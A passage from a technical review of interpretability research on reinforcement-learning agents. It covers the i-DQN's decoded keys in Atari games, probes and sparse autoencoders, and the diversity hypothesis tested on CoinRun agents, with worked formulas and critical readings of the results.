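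An ordinary DQN turns the screen into a list of numbers and passes the list through a dense layer that outputs the Q-values. The i-DQN replaces that last layer with a set of stored reference points, called keys:

1. Three convolutional layers and a dense layer turn the four stacked frames into an embedding h(s), a list of 256 numbers.
2. Each action a has 20 keys, written hᵢᵃ, and each key is also a list of 256 numbers. The keys start out random, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the network.
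3. Each key has a fixed value vᵢ, which stands for a possible return between −25 and 25. Annasamy and Sycara draw the 20 values once, before training, and use the same ones for every action.
4. The network takes the dot product of the embedding with each key (it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results). A softmax then turns the 20 dot products into attention weights that add up to 1:

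wᵢᵃ(s) = exp(h(s) · hᵢᵃ) / Σⱼ exp(h(s) · hⱼᵃ)

5. The Q-value is the weighted sum of the fixed values:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢᵃ(s) vᵢ

Suppose an action has only three keys, whose values are −20, 5 and 25 and whose dot products with the current embedding are 0, 1 and 3. The exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, which add up to 23.80, so the weights are about 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844. The Q-value is then 0.042 × (−20) + 0.114 × 5 + 0.844 × 25, or about 20.8. Most of it comes from the third key, as a reader can see from the terms of the sum.

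The weights also show how certain the estimate is. If they are the probabilities of the different returns, their standard deviation is

U(s, a) = √(Σᵢ wᵢᵃ(s) vᵢ² − Q(s, a)²).

The paper prints the two terms under the root in the opposite order, which would make the difference negative. In the example, the correct formula gives √(547.0 − 433.7), or about 10.6. During training, the agent picks the action with the highest Q + 0.01 U, so uncertainty adds about 0.1 to this action's total. Annasamy and Sycara say this exploration rule helps the agent reach high scores quickly. But the scores did not change significantly when they multiplied U by 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, so something else may explain the fast learning.

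### Four losses and a decoder

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- The Bellman error, with weight 1, is the square of the gap that ordinary Q-learning corrects.
- The distributional error, also with weight 1, compares whole sets of attention weights. It takes the weights for the best action in the next state, discounts each return and adds the reward, then redistributes the probabilities over the fixed values. If the result is pᵢ, the loss is −Σ pᵢ log wᵢᵃ(s). (The printed formula leaves out the logarithm.)
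- The reconstruction error, with weight 0.05, is half the squared difference between the real screen and a copy that a decoder rebuilds from h(s). The decoder has a dense layer followed by layers that roughly reverse the convolutions.
- The diversity error, with weight 0.01, is ‖AAᵀ − I‖², where each row of A holds the attention weights for one state in a training batch. It penalises states that share keys, because training can otherwise collapse onto a few of them.

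The decoder learns to turn embeddings into screens, and since a key is a list of the same length as an embedding, the decoder can also turn a key into a picture. Annasamy and Sycara call this inverting the key. The picture for "right, 25" should show what leads the network to predict a return of 25 for going right, whatever the input screen.

Raising the weight on reconstruction from 0.05 to 0.5 and then to 5 improved the images, but the Ms Pac-Man score fell to about 3,245 and then 3,013, roughly half of what it was at 0.05.

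### Scores and pictures

The i-DQN played well enough to be worth explaining, at least in some games. The table compares it with two other variants of the DQN. One of them, distributional DQN, also predicts a distribution of returns.

| Game | i-DQN, 10 million frames | Double DQN, 10 million | Double DQN, 200 million | Distributional DQN, 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pac-Man | 6,132 | 2,251 | 2,711 | 3,769 |
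| Qbert | 19,138 | 10,227 | 15,089 | 16,956 |
| Frostbite | 3,968 | 754 | 1,683 | 3,938 |
| Alien | 2,381 | 1,533 | 3,748 | 4,056 |
| Space Invaders | 979 | 563 | 2,526 | 6,869 |

After 10 million frames, the i-DQN outperformed Annasamy and Sycara's own Double DQN in all eight games they tried. Its figures average the best result from each of three runs, which somewhat overstates its performance. In Space Invaders it still played poorly compared with fully trained agents, and much of the evidence for shallow features comes from that game.

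In Ms Pac-Man, the pictures for a return of 25 showed yellow blobs in many places, with a different pattern for each action. The player is yellow, so Annasamy and Sycara suggest that the network has memorised positions, so that when the player is at a spot marked for "right", the agent goes right and expects a return of 25. They show screens where the agent's choice fits this reading. In Space Invaders, the pictures resembled specific combinations of the player's and aliens' positions from training. The pictures were clearer for actions that the agent took often, such as right, down-left and up-left in Ms Pac-Man, which together made up nearly 65 per cent of its actions in that game. Most of the pictures for Pong and Qbert were noisy.

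### The extra pellet and the inverted triangle

Annasamy and Sycara then devised situations to test the idea of memorised positions. Their software gave no direct access to the game's state, so a person had to play until the game reached each situation. Witty and colleagues call such states off-policy.

In Ms Pac-Man, the altered screen had an extra pellet right beside a route the agent had followed in training. The agent did not eat the pellet and kept to its usual route. Its attention weights were highly concentrated at first, so it was confident in its choices. Annasamy and Sycara infer that the embedding probably did not encode the pellet.

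In Space Invaders, the agent usually shot from the far left of the screen. This cleared a roughly triangular formation of aliens and took the agent to the next level. When the triangle was upside down, the agent shot from the left again and failed to clear it.

For a third example, they combined four training screens by taking the brightest value of each pixel. This produced an image the game would never display, with the player in several places at once. The attention weights strongly favoured all four actions they examined, and the saliency map for each action picked out nearly the same regions as on the original screens. They take this as a sign that the keys respond to separate regions of the board and do not model how the objects in those regions are related.

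The decoded keys look like fixed arrangements, and the agent repeats its training actions when the arrangement changes. From this, they infer that the convolutional layers extract "situational features" and that the agent has learned no general relation between the player and pellets or ghosts. They add that training does not push the network to learn one, since features of particular situations are enough to fit a finite set of examples. This is a good reason to suspect shallow features, but a network can learn something useful even when training does not require it, as the maze agents with 10,000 training levels did.

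### An agreement score of 31 per cent

Annasamy and Sycara also measured how well the pictures predict the agent's actions:

1. Decode every key into a picture.
2. Compare the current screen with each picture by cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two lists of pixels.
3. Turn the similarities into weights with a softmax and use them in place of the attention weights to choose an action.
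4. Count how often this action matches the one the agent chose, averaged over five runs.

The fidelity score is measured over the states that the agent visits in its own play. Several decoders were tried, including an autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds the screen, and a variational autoencoder, which also adds noise to the compressed version. The variational autoencoder's setting β controls how strongly training regularises that compressed version.

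| Ms Pac-Man input | Autoencoder | Variational, β = 0 | Variational, β = 0.01 | Deeper variational, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 30.8% | 29.8% | 16.8% | 23.7% |
| Grey, rescaled | 19.9% | 18.1% | 11.0% | 14.6% |

Random guessing among the game's nine actions would score about 11 per cent. The best decoder scored almost three times that, but random guessing is too easy a standard. If three actions account for nearly 65 per cent of the agent's choices, the most common one accounts for at least 21 or 22 per cent. Always guessing that action, without looking at the pictures, would score higher than most of the decoders in the table.

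*When Does Reward Teach State?*, a 2026 paper on reading information out of a policy's features, uses a correction that suits this case. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) divides the improvement over the most frequent answer by the largest improvement possible:

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

The best set of pictures gives an accuracy of 0.308, and the majority share is at least 0.217. Recovery, the fraction of the gap between a constant guess and perfect prediction that the pictures close, is therefore at most about 0.12.

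Annasamy and Sycara say that agreement of 80 to 90 per cent would have suggested that the network memorises configurations of objects. By that standard, they did not confirm their hypothesis. They attribute the shortfall partly to the decoder, which was not trained on any keys.

The way they compare images may also be a problem. Dot products between embeddings and keys can be any size, and in the worked example the key with value 25 gets 20 times the weight of the key with value −20. The cosine similarity of two images without negative pixels is always between 0 and 1, so no picture can get more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. Since most of the screen is the same maze every time, the weights must be nearly equal, and the predicted action depends on tiny differences between them. A low score could therefore mean that the network hasn't memorised configurations, that the decoder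 draws keys badly, or that the comparison doesn't distinguish images well enough.

### What a decoded key can show

The decoder was not trained on keys, which is a serious problem. Annasamy and Sycara point out that the keys lie among the embeddings in a t-SNE plot, which draws long lists of numbers as points on a plane and keeps similar ones together where possible. But a dot product depends on length as well as direction, so a key can match a state strongly without being close to it. When Annasamy and Sycara decoded points along a path from a key to the embedding of a real screen, shapes and colours were not always clear near the key.

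Decoders do much better on familiar kinds of input. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a decoder trained on 10,000 frames to rebuild Boxing screens from two lists of features, one for each boxer. It produced recognisable positions on 1,000 other frames. Those test inputs came from the same process as the training inputs, whereas the i-DQN's keys are free parameters that correspond to no screen.

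Even a perfect decoder would have trouble showing a relation between objects. Suppose a key responded whenever there was a pellet just to the player's right, anywhere in the maze. The decoder can only output a picture, which has to put the player somewhere. Since it was trained to minimise squared error, it would probably blend many possible screens and produce faint players all over the maze. Annasamy and Sycara saw yellow blobs in many places and read them as a list of memorised positions, but the same blobs could come from a feature that doesn't depend on where the player is.

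The losses also push the network towards fixed arrangements. The reconstruction error requires the embedding to record where everything is, even if the policy doesn't need that information. The diversity error penalises states for sharing keys, even when they require the same action and have the same expected return. A batch has 32 states and each action has only 20 keys, so this penalty can never reach zero. Its weight is small, but it makes the network resemble a lookup table more closely.

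The result of the pellet test has other possible explanations. The pellet covers only a few pixels, so a decoder could leave it out with little added error, and the embedding might lack it for that reason. Or the embedding might include the pellet without this affecting the choice of action. The i-DQN's Q-values also can't exceed 25. A pellet in Ms Pac-Man is worth 10 points, and the published settings indicate that rewards were not clipped. If the agent trained on raw points, three pellets in quick succession would exceed the highest return it can represent, and a fourth would make no difference to its estimate.

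More training might have helped, since 10 million frames is a twentieth of the usual amount, but that isn't a safe assumption. Witty and colleagues trained an Amidar agent for about 50 million decisions, and it still failed when a few segments of the board were already filled in.

Results from such an unusual network may also not apply to others. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) distinguishes between changing a network to make it interpretable, as with the i-DQN, and studying networks in common use. Annasamy and Sycara partly answer this objection in their supplement, where a plain Double DQN also fails a hand-made test in Ms Pac-Man. This makes it less likely that the keys caused the failure, but it is only one more example. They chose the situations after watching the agents play, and they don't report how often an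 agent takes a nearby pellet in ordinary play, which would be the natural comparison.

### How much Atari play requires deep features

Another way to judge the claim is to measure how well an agent can play with features known to be simple. If such agents do badly, successful networks have probably learned more than simple features.

Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the features by hand and learned only a linear weighting of them, with no hidden layers. Their first set of features records facts such as "there is a yellow pixel three tiles below a red pixel", wherever on the screen the pair appears. An older set, BASS, records pairs of coloured tiles at fixed positions. In Pong, switching from fixed to relative positions raised the average score from −19.0 to 4.9. The relative features beat BASS and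 three other older sets in 41 of 53 games.

To capture movement, they then added pairs that compare the current screen with the one five frames earlier. They also grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into blobs. The full set has about 115 million possible features, most of which never occur. They trained 24 agents on each of 49 games and compared them with the DQN's published scores. The median agent beat the DQN in 21 games, and the best agent beat it in 32. The comparison is rough because the DQN's scores came from a single run per game, at the point in training where it performed best. Liang and colleagues think their method is probably slightly worse overall.

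Atari games therefore often don't need many layers, but these hand-built features describe relations, so they are not shallow in Annasamy and Sycara's sense. The large gain in Pong shows that relations are useful, at least to a linear learner. Liang and colleagues suggest that the DQN succeeds because of the general form of its features, which a convolutional network can make independent of position. They infer this from similar scores, which a DQN could get in some other way. They also found that the DQN did better in Breakout and Space Invaders, where using the whole screen helps. A feature for the whole alien formation could explain part of that advantage, and could also be what fails when the formation is upside down.

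*Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux, 2018) provides a better test of shallow features. Its system builds a dictionary of images while it plays. It describes each new screen by choosing the most similar stored image, subtracting it and repeating the process on what remains. If too much is left at the end, the system adds the remainder to the dictionary. In Qbert, the first stored image showed the background, and later ones showed lit cubes, the player and an enemy. Each stored image covers the whole screen, so it represents an object in one particular place, and the code for a screen only lists which images are present. A network with one neuron per action, between 6 and 18 in total, then chooses the action.

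Cuccu and colleagues' system scored 4,600 in Phoenix, compared with 1,762 and 4,041 for two much larger networks trained by evolutionary methods. In Qbert it scored 1,250, near the top of a range from 148 to 1,350. It did badly in Demon Attack (325 against 1,167 and 3,590) and Seaquest. So an agent can play respectably using features tied to particular positions, but they stopped every run after 1,000 frames, about 17 seconds at normal speed. The opening of an Atari game is the easiest part to handle with stored images because it varies little. They also did not compare their system with a DQN.

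Agents may not need learned visual features. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) gave the convolutional layers random weights and trained only the later layers. Three such agents scored 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7 in Pong, where 21 is perfect. Of three agents with ordinary trained convolutions, two scored above 20 and the third scored 14.4. Pong agents can therefore play well with random visual features, as long as the later layers can pick out useful combinations of them.

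In Breakout, by contrast, three agents with random convolutions scored between 49 and 63 with sticky actions, while an agent with trained convolutions scored 298. Three other agents with random convolutions, trained in the deterministic game, averaged 292 there but only 61 with sticky actions. Two of them lost more than 90 per cent of their score, which suggests that their play depended on a familiar sequence of screens. Norton, an independent researcher, did few runs per condition, and the Breakout comparison has only one fully trained agent, so the size of the difference is uncertain. His training method was also unreliable for ordinary networks, with only 2 of 14 attempts reaching expert level in Pong.

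Good features don't prevent shortcuts either. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), Pong agents received six numbers instead of a picture: the heights of both paddles and the ball's position and velocity. The agents won by a perfect 21 points on average, yet their networks still relied on the opponent's paddle, the same flaw earlier work had found. Visual features can't be the cause, because the agents had none to learn. So a shortcut in a pixel-based agent doesn't by itself show that the agent's features are shallow.

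### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe tests more directly what the features contain. Researchers record a network's features on many screens, then train a linear model to predict a fact about the game from them, such as the ball's position. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019), probes did poorly on the features of PPO agents trained for 50 million frames, compared with the baselines. The paper calls this a first attempt and says more thorough work is needed. The result fits the idea that policies learn little about objects, but a probe can also fail because the network stores a fact in a form that a linear model can't extract.

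A network can learn to represent the ball's position in Pong. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) applies probes to IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate a game instead of playing it. Linear probes explained 97 and 98 per cent of the variation in the ball's position. A policy may not represent the ball as well, because it can get its reward by using the position of the opponent's paddle, whereas a simulator has to draw the ball in the right place.

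A probe for deep features would have to look for a relation, such as "there is a pellet ahead", so finding the ball's position would not show that the policy has them. The nearest example comes from another game, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that linear probes can read from an agent's features which squares it will step onto and which it will push boxes off, so a policy trained on reward can learn more than visual arrangements.

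*When Does Reward Teach State?* warns that a probe can look successful even if the features track very little, because an agent's own play may keep the environment in a small set of states. The paper therefore tests probes on random play as well.

With a probe, the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder proposes features by itself. It addresses superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so that a single unit responds to several unrelated things. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes the remedy as learning a dictionary of directions, of which only a few are active at any moment. One common version, used in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), works as follows:

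z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

a = the K largest entries of z, with all others set to zero

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here h is the network's activity at one moment, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. That study used 2,048 features with K = 64 and trained on 500 attempts by a robot policy that takes camera images and written instructions. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature in the network's activity.

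Unlike a key in the i-DQN, such a feature has no action or return attached to it, and no decoder turns it into a screen. A researcher has to look at the situations in which it is active to find out what it means, so the method still depends partly on inputs. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this step more systematic for an agent in a rule-learning game by scoring features against concepts that people defined beforehand, such as the shape the agent selected. Its autoencoder also has to predict the agent's action preferences from the sparse code, which helps the code keep information that matters for behaviour.

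The results so far are mixed. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the 32 numbers the network holds for each board square. Every interpretable feature they found was already present in one of those numbers. For features that indicate the agent's next action, the autoencoder's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was on average 5.9 per cent lower than that of the individual numbers. With only 32 numbers per square, there may have been little superposition to undo. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns that a robot policy's internal representations need not consist of clean, transferable concepts, so an autoencoder should not be expected to find them. It also mentions work that uses statistics of features' activity to sort them into general and memorised ones.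 Testing the claim about shallow features requires this kind of sorting, but these studies examine robots, a rule-learning game and Sokoban, and none applies sparse autoencoders to a DQN that plays Atari from pixels.

### What "shallow" has been shown to mean

In behaviour, "shallow" means that an agent repeats a trained response when a change in the objects calls for a different one. Annasamy and Sycara showed this in a few situations, for i-DQN agents in Ms Pac-Man and Space Invaders and a Double DQN in Ms Pac-Man. Many more agents, including ones with 20 times as much training, failed in similar ways in later experiments in Amidar and in the modified games of Blüml and colleagues. The behavioural claim is therefore well supported for agents that learn from pixels in a single, unvarying Atari game.

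The claim that such agents have no features for relations between objects is much less certain. The decoded keys can't establish it, because they predict the agent's actions poorly and would look similar whether or not the agent had such features. Witty and colleagues found that frozen convolutional layers gave no consistent advantage in a modified Amidar, which fits the claim, but those layers could still contain relational features that were no use in the new game. Hand-built and random features can also produce good scores, so you can't tell from a score which kind of features an agent has. It would be wrong to extend the claim to deep reinforcement learning in general, given the Sokoban results.

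An intervention on the features would be a better test. *When Does Reward Teach State?* describes how to find the direction in a network's activity that encodes a fact, change the activity along that direction, and check whether the action changes as the fact would require. An equally large change in a random direction serves as the comparison. For Ms Pac-Man, the fact could be that a pellet lies to the player's right. If the same change made the agent turn right all over the maze, including places where it had never met a pellet on that side, its policy would be using a relation between the player and the pellet. If the change worked only at a few familiar spots, Annasamy and Sycara's description would be correct.

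## Using varied training levels to get readable features

The Atari agents that Annasamy and Sycara studied played one unvarying game, where features tied to particular screens were enough to earn reward. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) instead studied an agent that played a newly generated level of CoinRun on every run. They identified several of its features, including one for coins and one for buzzsaws, and checked these labels by editing the network's weights. When they trained another agent on only 100 levels, they could interpret far fewer features. They suspected that varied training makes features readable.

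The network receives one colour image of 64 by 64 pixels at a time and has no memory, so the game shows the agent's horizontal and vertical speed through the shades of two small squares in the top left corner. Five convolutional layers and two dense layers lead to ten outputs, nine for the actions and one for the value function. The coin is the only reward, so the value function estimates the agent's chance of finishing the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 for each remaining step. After about 2 billion steps of training with PPO, the agent failed about one level in 200.

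### From channels to named features

The procedure has five steps:

1. Let the agent play, save a few thousand frames spaced well apart, and record the 32 channels of the third convolutional layer at every position in each frame.
2. Factor these records into a small number of components.
3. Name each component by looking at the parts of real frames where it responds most strongly.
4. Work out how much each component adds to or takes from the value estimate.
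5. Remove a component from the network and count what the agent then collides with.

The second step uses non-negative matrix factorisation:

A ≈ UV, with no negative entries in U or V

A has one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. Each row of V is a component, a fixed mixture of channels, and U gives the strength of each component at each position. Components can only add, never cancel, which tends to make them easier to read. Here most components were close to a single channel, so the factorisation mainly selected which channels to look at. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports a similar result for sparse autoencoders, whose readable features were already present in single channels.

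For the third step, Hilton and colleagues displayed the patches that activated each component most and wrote the labels by hand. Among 16 components they found a coin, the corner of a box and several ends of platforms. Other labels were less definite, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and one ended in a question mark. They then searched separately at each position for the frame that activated each component most, and found that a coin component had an unrelated meaning in the top left corner, where it responded to a white square that shows the agent is moving right at full speed.

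The fourth step uses integrated gradients. If a is the layer's activity and F is the rest of the network up to the value estimate, the attribution is

a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The entries of the result add up to F(a) − F(0), so they divide the value estimate among positions and channels without a remainder. Suppose that F multiplies two activities and that these are 2 and 3. Integrated gradients assign 3 to each, which adds up to the correct total of 6. A simpler method, which multiplies each activity by the gradient at the end point, assigns 6 to each and so counts everything twice.

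Hilton and colleagues got the most useful components by factoring these attributions instead of the raw activity, because a channel can respond strongly to something that makes no difference to the value. They overlaid each component on recordings of play in a different colour, which helped explain some brief errors in the value estimate. In one case, the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, had activated the coin component. In another, it dropped from 94 to 85 per cent, mostly because the crouching agent looked like a buzzsaw against a mottled background. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

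Some attributions had the wrong sign. The researchers' best guess is that this is because the level generator places certain objects together, such as the coin and long wall at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the value estimate by 2 points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate on every ordinary level. For the same reason, a component that detects coins and raises the value estimate doesn't show that the agent seeks coins. Langosco and colleagues' agents ran past a coin that was not at the end.

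### Checking the labels by editing the weights

To blind the agent to a component v, Hilton and colleagues multiplied the weights of the next layer by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²,

which removes v from everything that layer receives and leaves the other directions alone. Since v is nearly a single channel, the effect is close to disconnecting that channel. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by the obstacle it hit. In the last row, the network is unedited but the buzzsaws are invisible.

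| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to left-moving enemies | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit caused the failures that the label predicts and left the rest of the agent's skill intact, apart from more collisions with enemies moving right. This side effect is easy to explain because enemies can turn round. The evidence here is much better than the evidence for most claims based on saliency maps.

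However, the edit only partly blinded the agent, causing about 39 per cent of the extra failures that invisible buzzsaws cause. Repeating the edit raised this to about half, but going further damaged other abilities. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the interface did not find. The claim that this component detects buzzsaws is therefore well tested, but the component explains less than half of how the agent avoids them.

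### The diversity hypothesis

The readable components all came from the third of the network's five convolutional layers. Hilton and colleagues had made this more likely by using five such layers instead of 12, which gathered the features for objects in one place. The layers below still seemed to contain mostly memorised colour arrangements, and those above contained mixtures of objects that the researchers found hard to decipher. These layers were hard to interpret even though the agent finished 99.5 per cent of new levels.

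"Understanding RL Vision" notes that the readable layer matches what the level generator varies. CoinRun rearranges its objects in every level, but it draws them from a small stock of images and never changes its rules. This observation led to the paper's diversity hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network will usually develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as colours, objects or rules, if and only if its training distribution is "diverse enough" there.

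The "only if" half is that readable features won't appear without variety. The reasoning is that people can only read features that are fairly general, and an agent trained with little variety can earn its reward by memorising instead. The "if" half is that variety brings readable features. Hilton and colleagues don't claim this always holds, since a network will only learn a feature that is also useful for the task. They expect it to hold very often because they think networks usually fail to generalise for lack of variety.

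The match between the layer with readable features and what the level generator varies is suggestive, but it is only one case. People already have words for objects, so the object layer of any network might be the easiest to label. The evidence would be stronger if the readable features moved to another layer in a game that varied its rules or its images.

### Seven sizes of training set

To test the hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues trained two networks on each of seven sets of levels, ranging in size from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two of the researchers then rated eight features of every network without being told how many levels it had trained on. They judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. In the table, each rater's column gives the percentage of features judged interpretable in the first and second network.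 Some of these percentages differ by less than 12.5 points, the equivalent of one feature in eight, so the raters could evidently give a feature partial credit.

| Training levels | Unseen levels finished | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 52.5 / 15.0 | 8.8 / 3.8 | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 22.5 / 13.8 | 8.8 / 6.3 | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 11.3 / 15.0 | 10.0 / 21.3 | 14.4% |
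| 3,000 | 90.1% | 45.0 / 23.8 | 26.3 / 45.0 | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 90.0 / 53.8 | 56.3 / 72.5 | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 75.0 / 90.0 | 90.0 / 83.8 | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 91.3 / 96.3 | 70.0 / 77.5 | 83.8% |

All 14 networks finished more than 99 per cent of their training levels, so their training scores would not have shown any of this. The overall rise is large, and both raters saw it in both networks.

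The smaller movements are much less certain. The average rating dips after 100 levels, but only because one rater gave 52.5 to a network the other rated at 8.8. Without that rating, the average at 100 levels is about 9 per cent, which is below the averages at 300 and 1,000 levels. Across the 14 networks, the two raters differed by 17 points on average.

Readability also improved later than generalisation. Going from 100 to 3,000 training levels raised the share of unseen levels finished by 27 points and the average rating by 15. Going from 3,000 to 10,000 raised the share finished by only 7 points but the rating by 33. An agent that finishes three quarters of new levels can evidently still have features that make little sense to people.

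Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings were subjective and noisy. The raters were not fully blind, because a smooth value curve can reveal that a network had few training levels. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which introduces selection bias. Hilton and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as "primarily illustrative".

### The agent that counted steps

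The agents trained on the fewest levels produced the smooth curve. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose steadily from the start of a run to the end, as it did for Raileanu and Fergus's agent in Ninja. A memorised count of the remaining steps would produce such a curve. If the agent always finishes its training levels and the coin is worth 1, the correct value rises from 0.905 when 100 steps remain to 0.990 when 10 remain.

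The features this network used for its count focused on irrelevant background objects. The raters gave such features lower scores because the background should not affect the value. But "it recognises the level by its background and counts the steps left" is a clear explanation, and apparently a true one. The ratings therefore partly measured whether a feature generalises, which makes a link between readability and generalisation easier to find.

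The features were also chosen for their effect on the value estimate. Raileanu and Fergus found that estimating value encourages memorisation more than choosing actions does. The features that guide the 100-level agent's actions might therefore be more readable than the ratings suggest, but nobody rated them separately.

In the seven-size experiment, level variety and generalisation rise together, so the results can't separate their effects. A better experiment would keep the number of levels fixed and change how well the agent generalises, for example by training one agent with DAAC and another with ordinary PPO on the same 200 levels. If the DAAC agent's features were more readable, generalisation would be the likely cause.

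### Clouds of colour

Hilton and colleagues had first tried a more common way of finding out what a unit responds to. Gradient-based feature visualisation starts with an image x of random noise and repeatedly changes its pixels to make a chosen unit more active:

x ← x + η ∇a(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activity and η sets the size of each change. The result is often recognisable for image classifiers trained on photographs, but for the CoinRun agent, every layer after the first gave only featureless clouds of colour.

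The researchers shifted the image slightly between steps, penalised extreme colours and tried targets other than the activity of one unit. They also retrained the agent on a version of the game that used generated images for its objects, and on images with added noise. None of these changes noticeably improved the pictures.

They think the cause is that an agent needs only simple vision to play CoinRun. *Network Randomization* (2019) counts 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground, 5 designs for the agent and 9 moving obstacles. These 54 designs allow 9,180 combinations, but new levels reuse the same designs. An agent can tell a buzzsaw from a coin by the arrangement of a few pixels. This works on every image the game can produce, but gradient ascent searches among images that are not from the game, which make up most possible images. In those, the same few pixels can activate the unit that detects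 buzzsaws even when there is no buzzsaw.

The attributions support this account. In one frame, the ten most important pairs of position and component accounted for more than 80 per cent of the total, so the value estimate depended mostly on a few small spots. Such a detector could be expected to mistake a background shape for a coin, as this one did. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) reports a similar shortcut in VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft. When the researchers made a brown villager stand still under tree leaves, VPT attacked it as if it were a tree and often killed it.

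An agent with crude detectors can therefore score almost perfectly on new levels, as long as they contain the same images as the old ones. The label "coin" is accurate for CoinRun's own frames, but relying on it for a coin drawn in another style would be risky.

Real frames avoid the problem because they come from the game itself, so the third step of the procedure uses them. They also show actual screens, which the i-DQN's decoded keys might not resemble. But they show only a unit's strongest responses. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how much people learn from such examples by showing them images that a unit responded to most and least, then asking which of two new images activated it more. With extreme test images, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent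 for guessing. Their accuracy fell drastically when the test images came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activity instead of the very top. A label based on the strongest examples may therefore be a poor guide to how a unit behaves the rest of the time.

The failed retraining is also a problem for the hypothesis, because generated images should have made the low-level features more readable, yet the pictures stayed just as bad. Hilton and colleagues suggest that variety matters relative to what the task requires. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because any failure could be attributed to the wrong kind of variety.

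### Memorised features that people can read

The closest recent test comes from robots. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. These models learn by copying demonstrations and not from reward, so the comparison with CoinRun is a loose one. The researchers defined a general feature as one that responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, in many different demonstrations. A memorised feature is specific to one demonstration, scene or narrow variant of a task. They labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset and trained a classifier to sort the rest by four statistics:

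- the share of demonstrations in which the feature is ever active;
- how often it switches on within a demonstration;
- how long it stays on;
- how strongly it responds at its peak.

After the model π0.5 was trained further on LIBERO, a dataset with 130 tasks, the classifier counted 97.4 per cent of its features as memorised. After training on DROID, which has 1,545 tasks in much more varied scenes, the figure was 89.2 per cent. More variety went with more general features, as the hypothesis requires. But part of the difference may come from the classifiers, because each dataset had its own. For a feature that is active in 40 per cent of demonstrations, switches on 1.5 times in each, stays on for a tenth of the run and peaks at 0.5, the published formulas give a 40 per cent probability of being general under the LIBERO classifier and 59 per cent under the DROID one.

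Readability did not follow the same pattern. Swann and colleagues judged 34 of 40 sampled features interpretable in the LIBERO model and 31 of 40 in the DROID model, which is not a statistically significant difference with samples this small. In one layer of the LIBERO model, 98 per cent of features were memorised and 18 of 20 sampled features were interpretable, so nearly all the readable features in that layer must have been memorised. Swann and colleagues counted a feature as interpretable if its activity consistently matched an event or scene that a person could identify. A feature that is active whenever one particular kitchen is in view meets that definition, though the CoinRun raters would probably have rated it lower.

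*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* argues that observing when a feature is active does not establish that it influences behaviour. Swann and colleagues did test the influence of two general features. When they strengthened one that is normally active just before a grasp, the robot hovered over the object without picking it up. But *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders* found that the part of π0.5 that processes images and language barely responded to edits of single features. The two studies made different kinds of edits, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they leave it unclear how much of the robot's behaviour such features explain. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) later used the same four statistics to compare two families of robot model, but that comparison does not test the effect of varied training.

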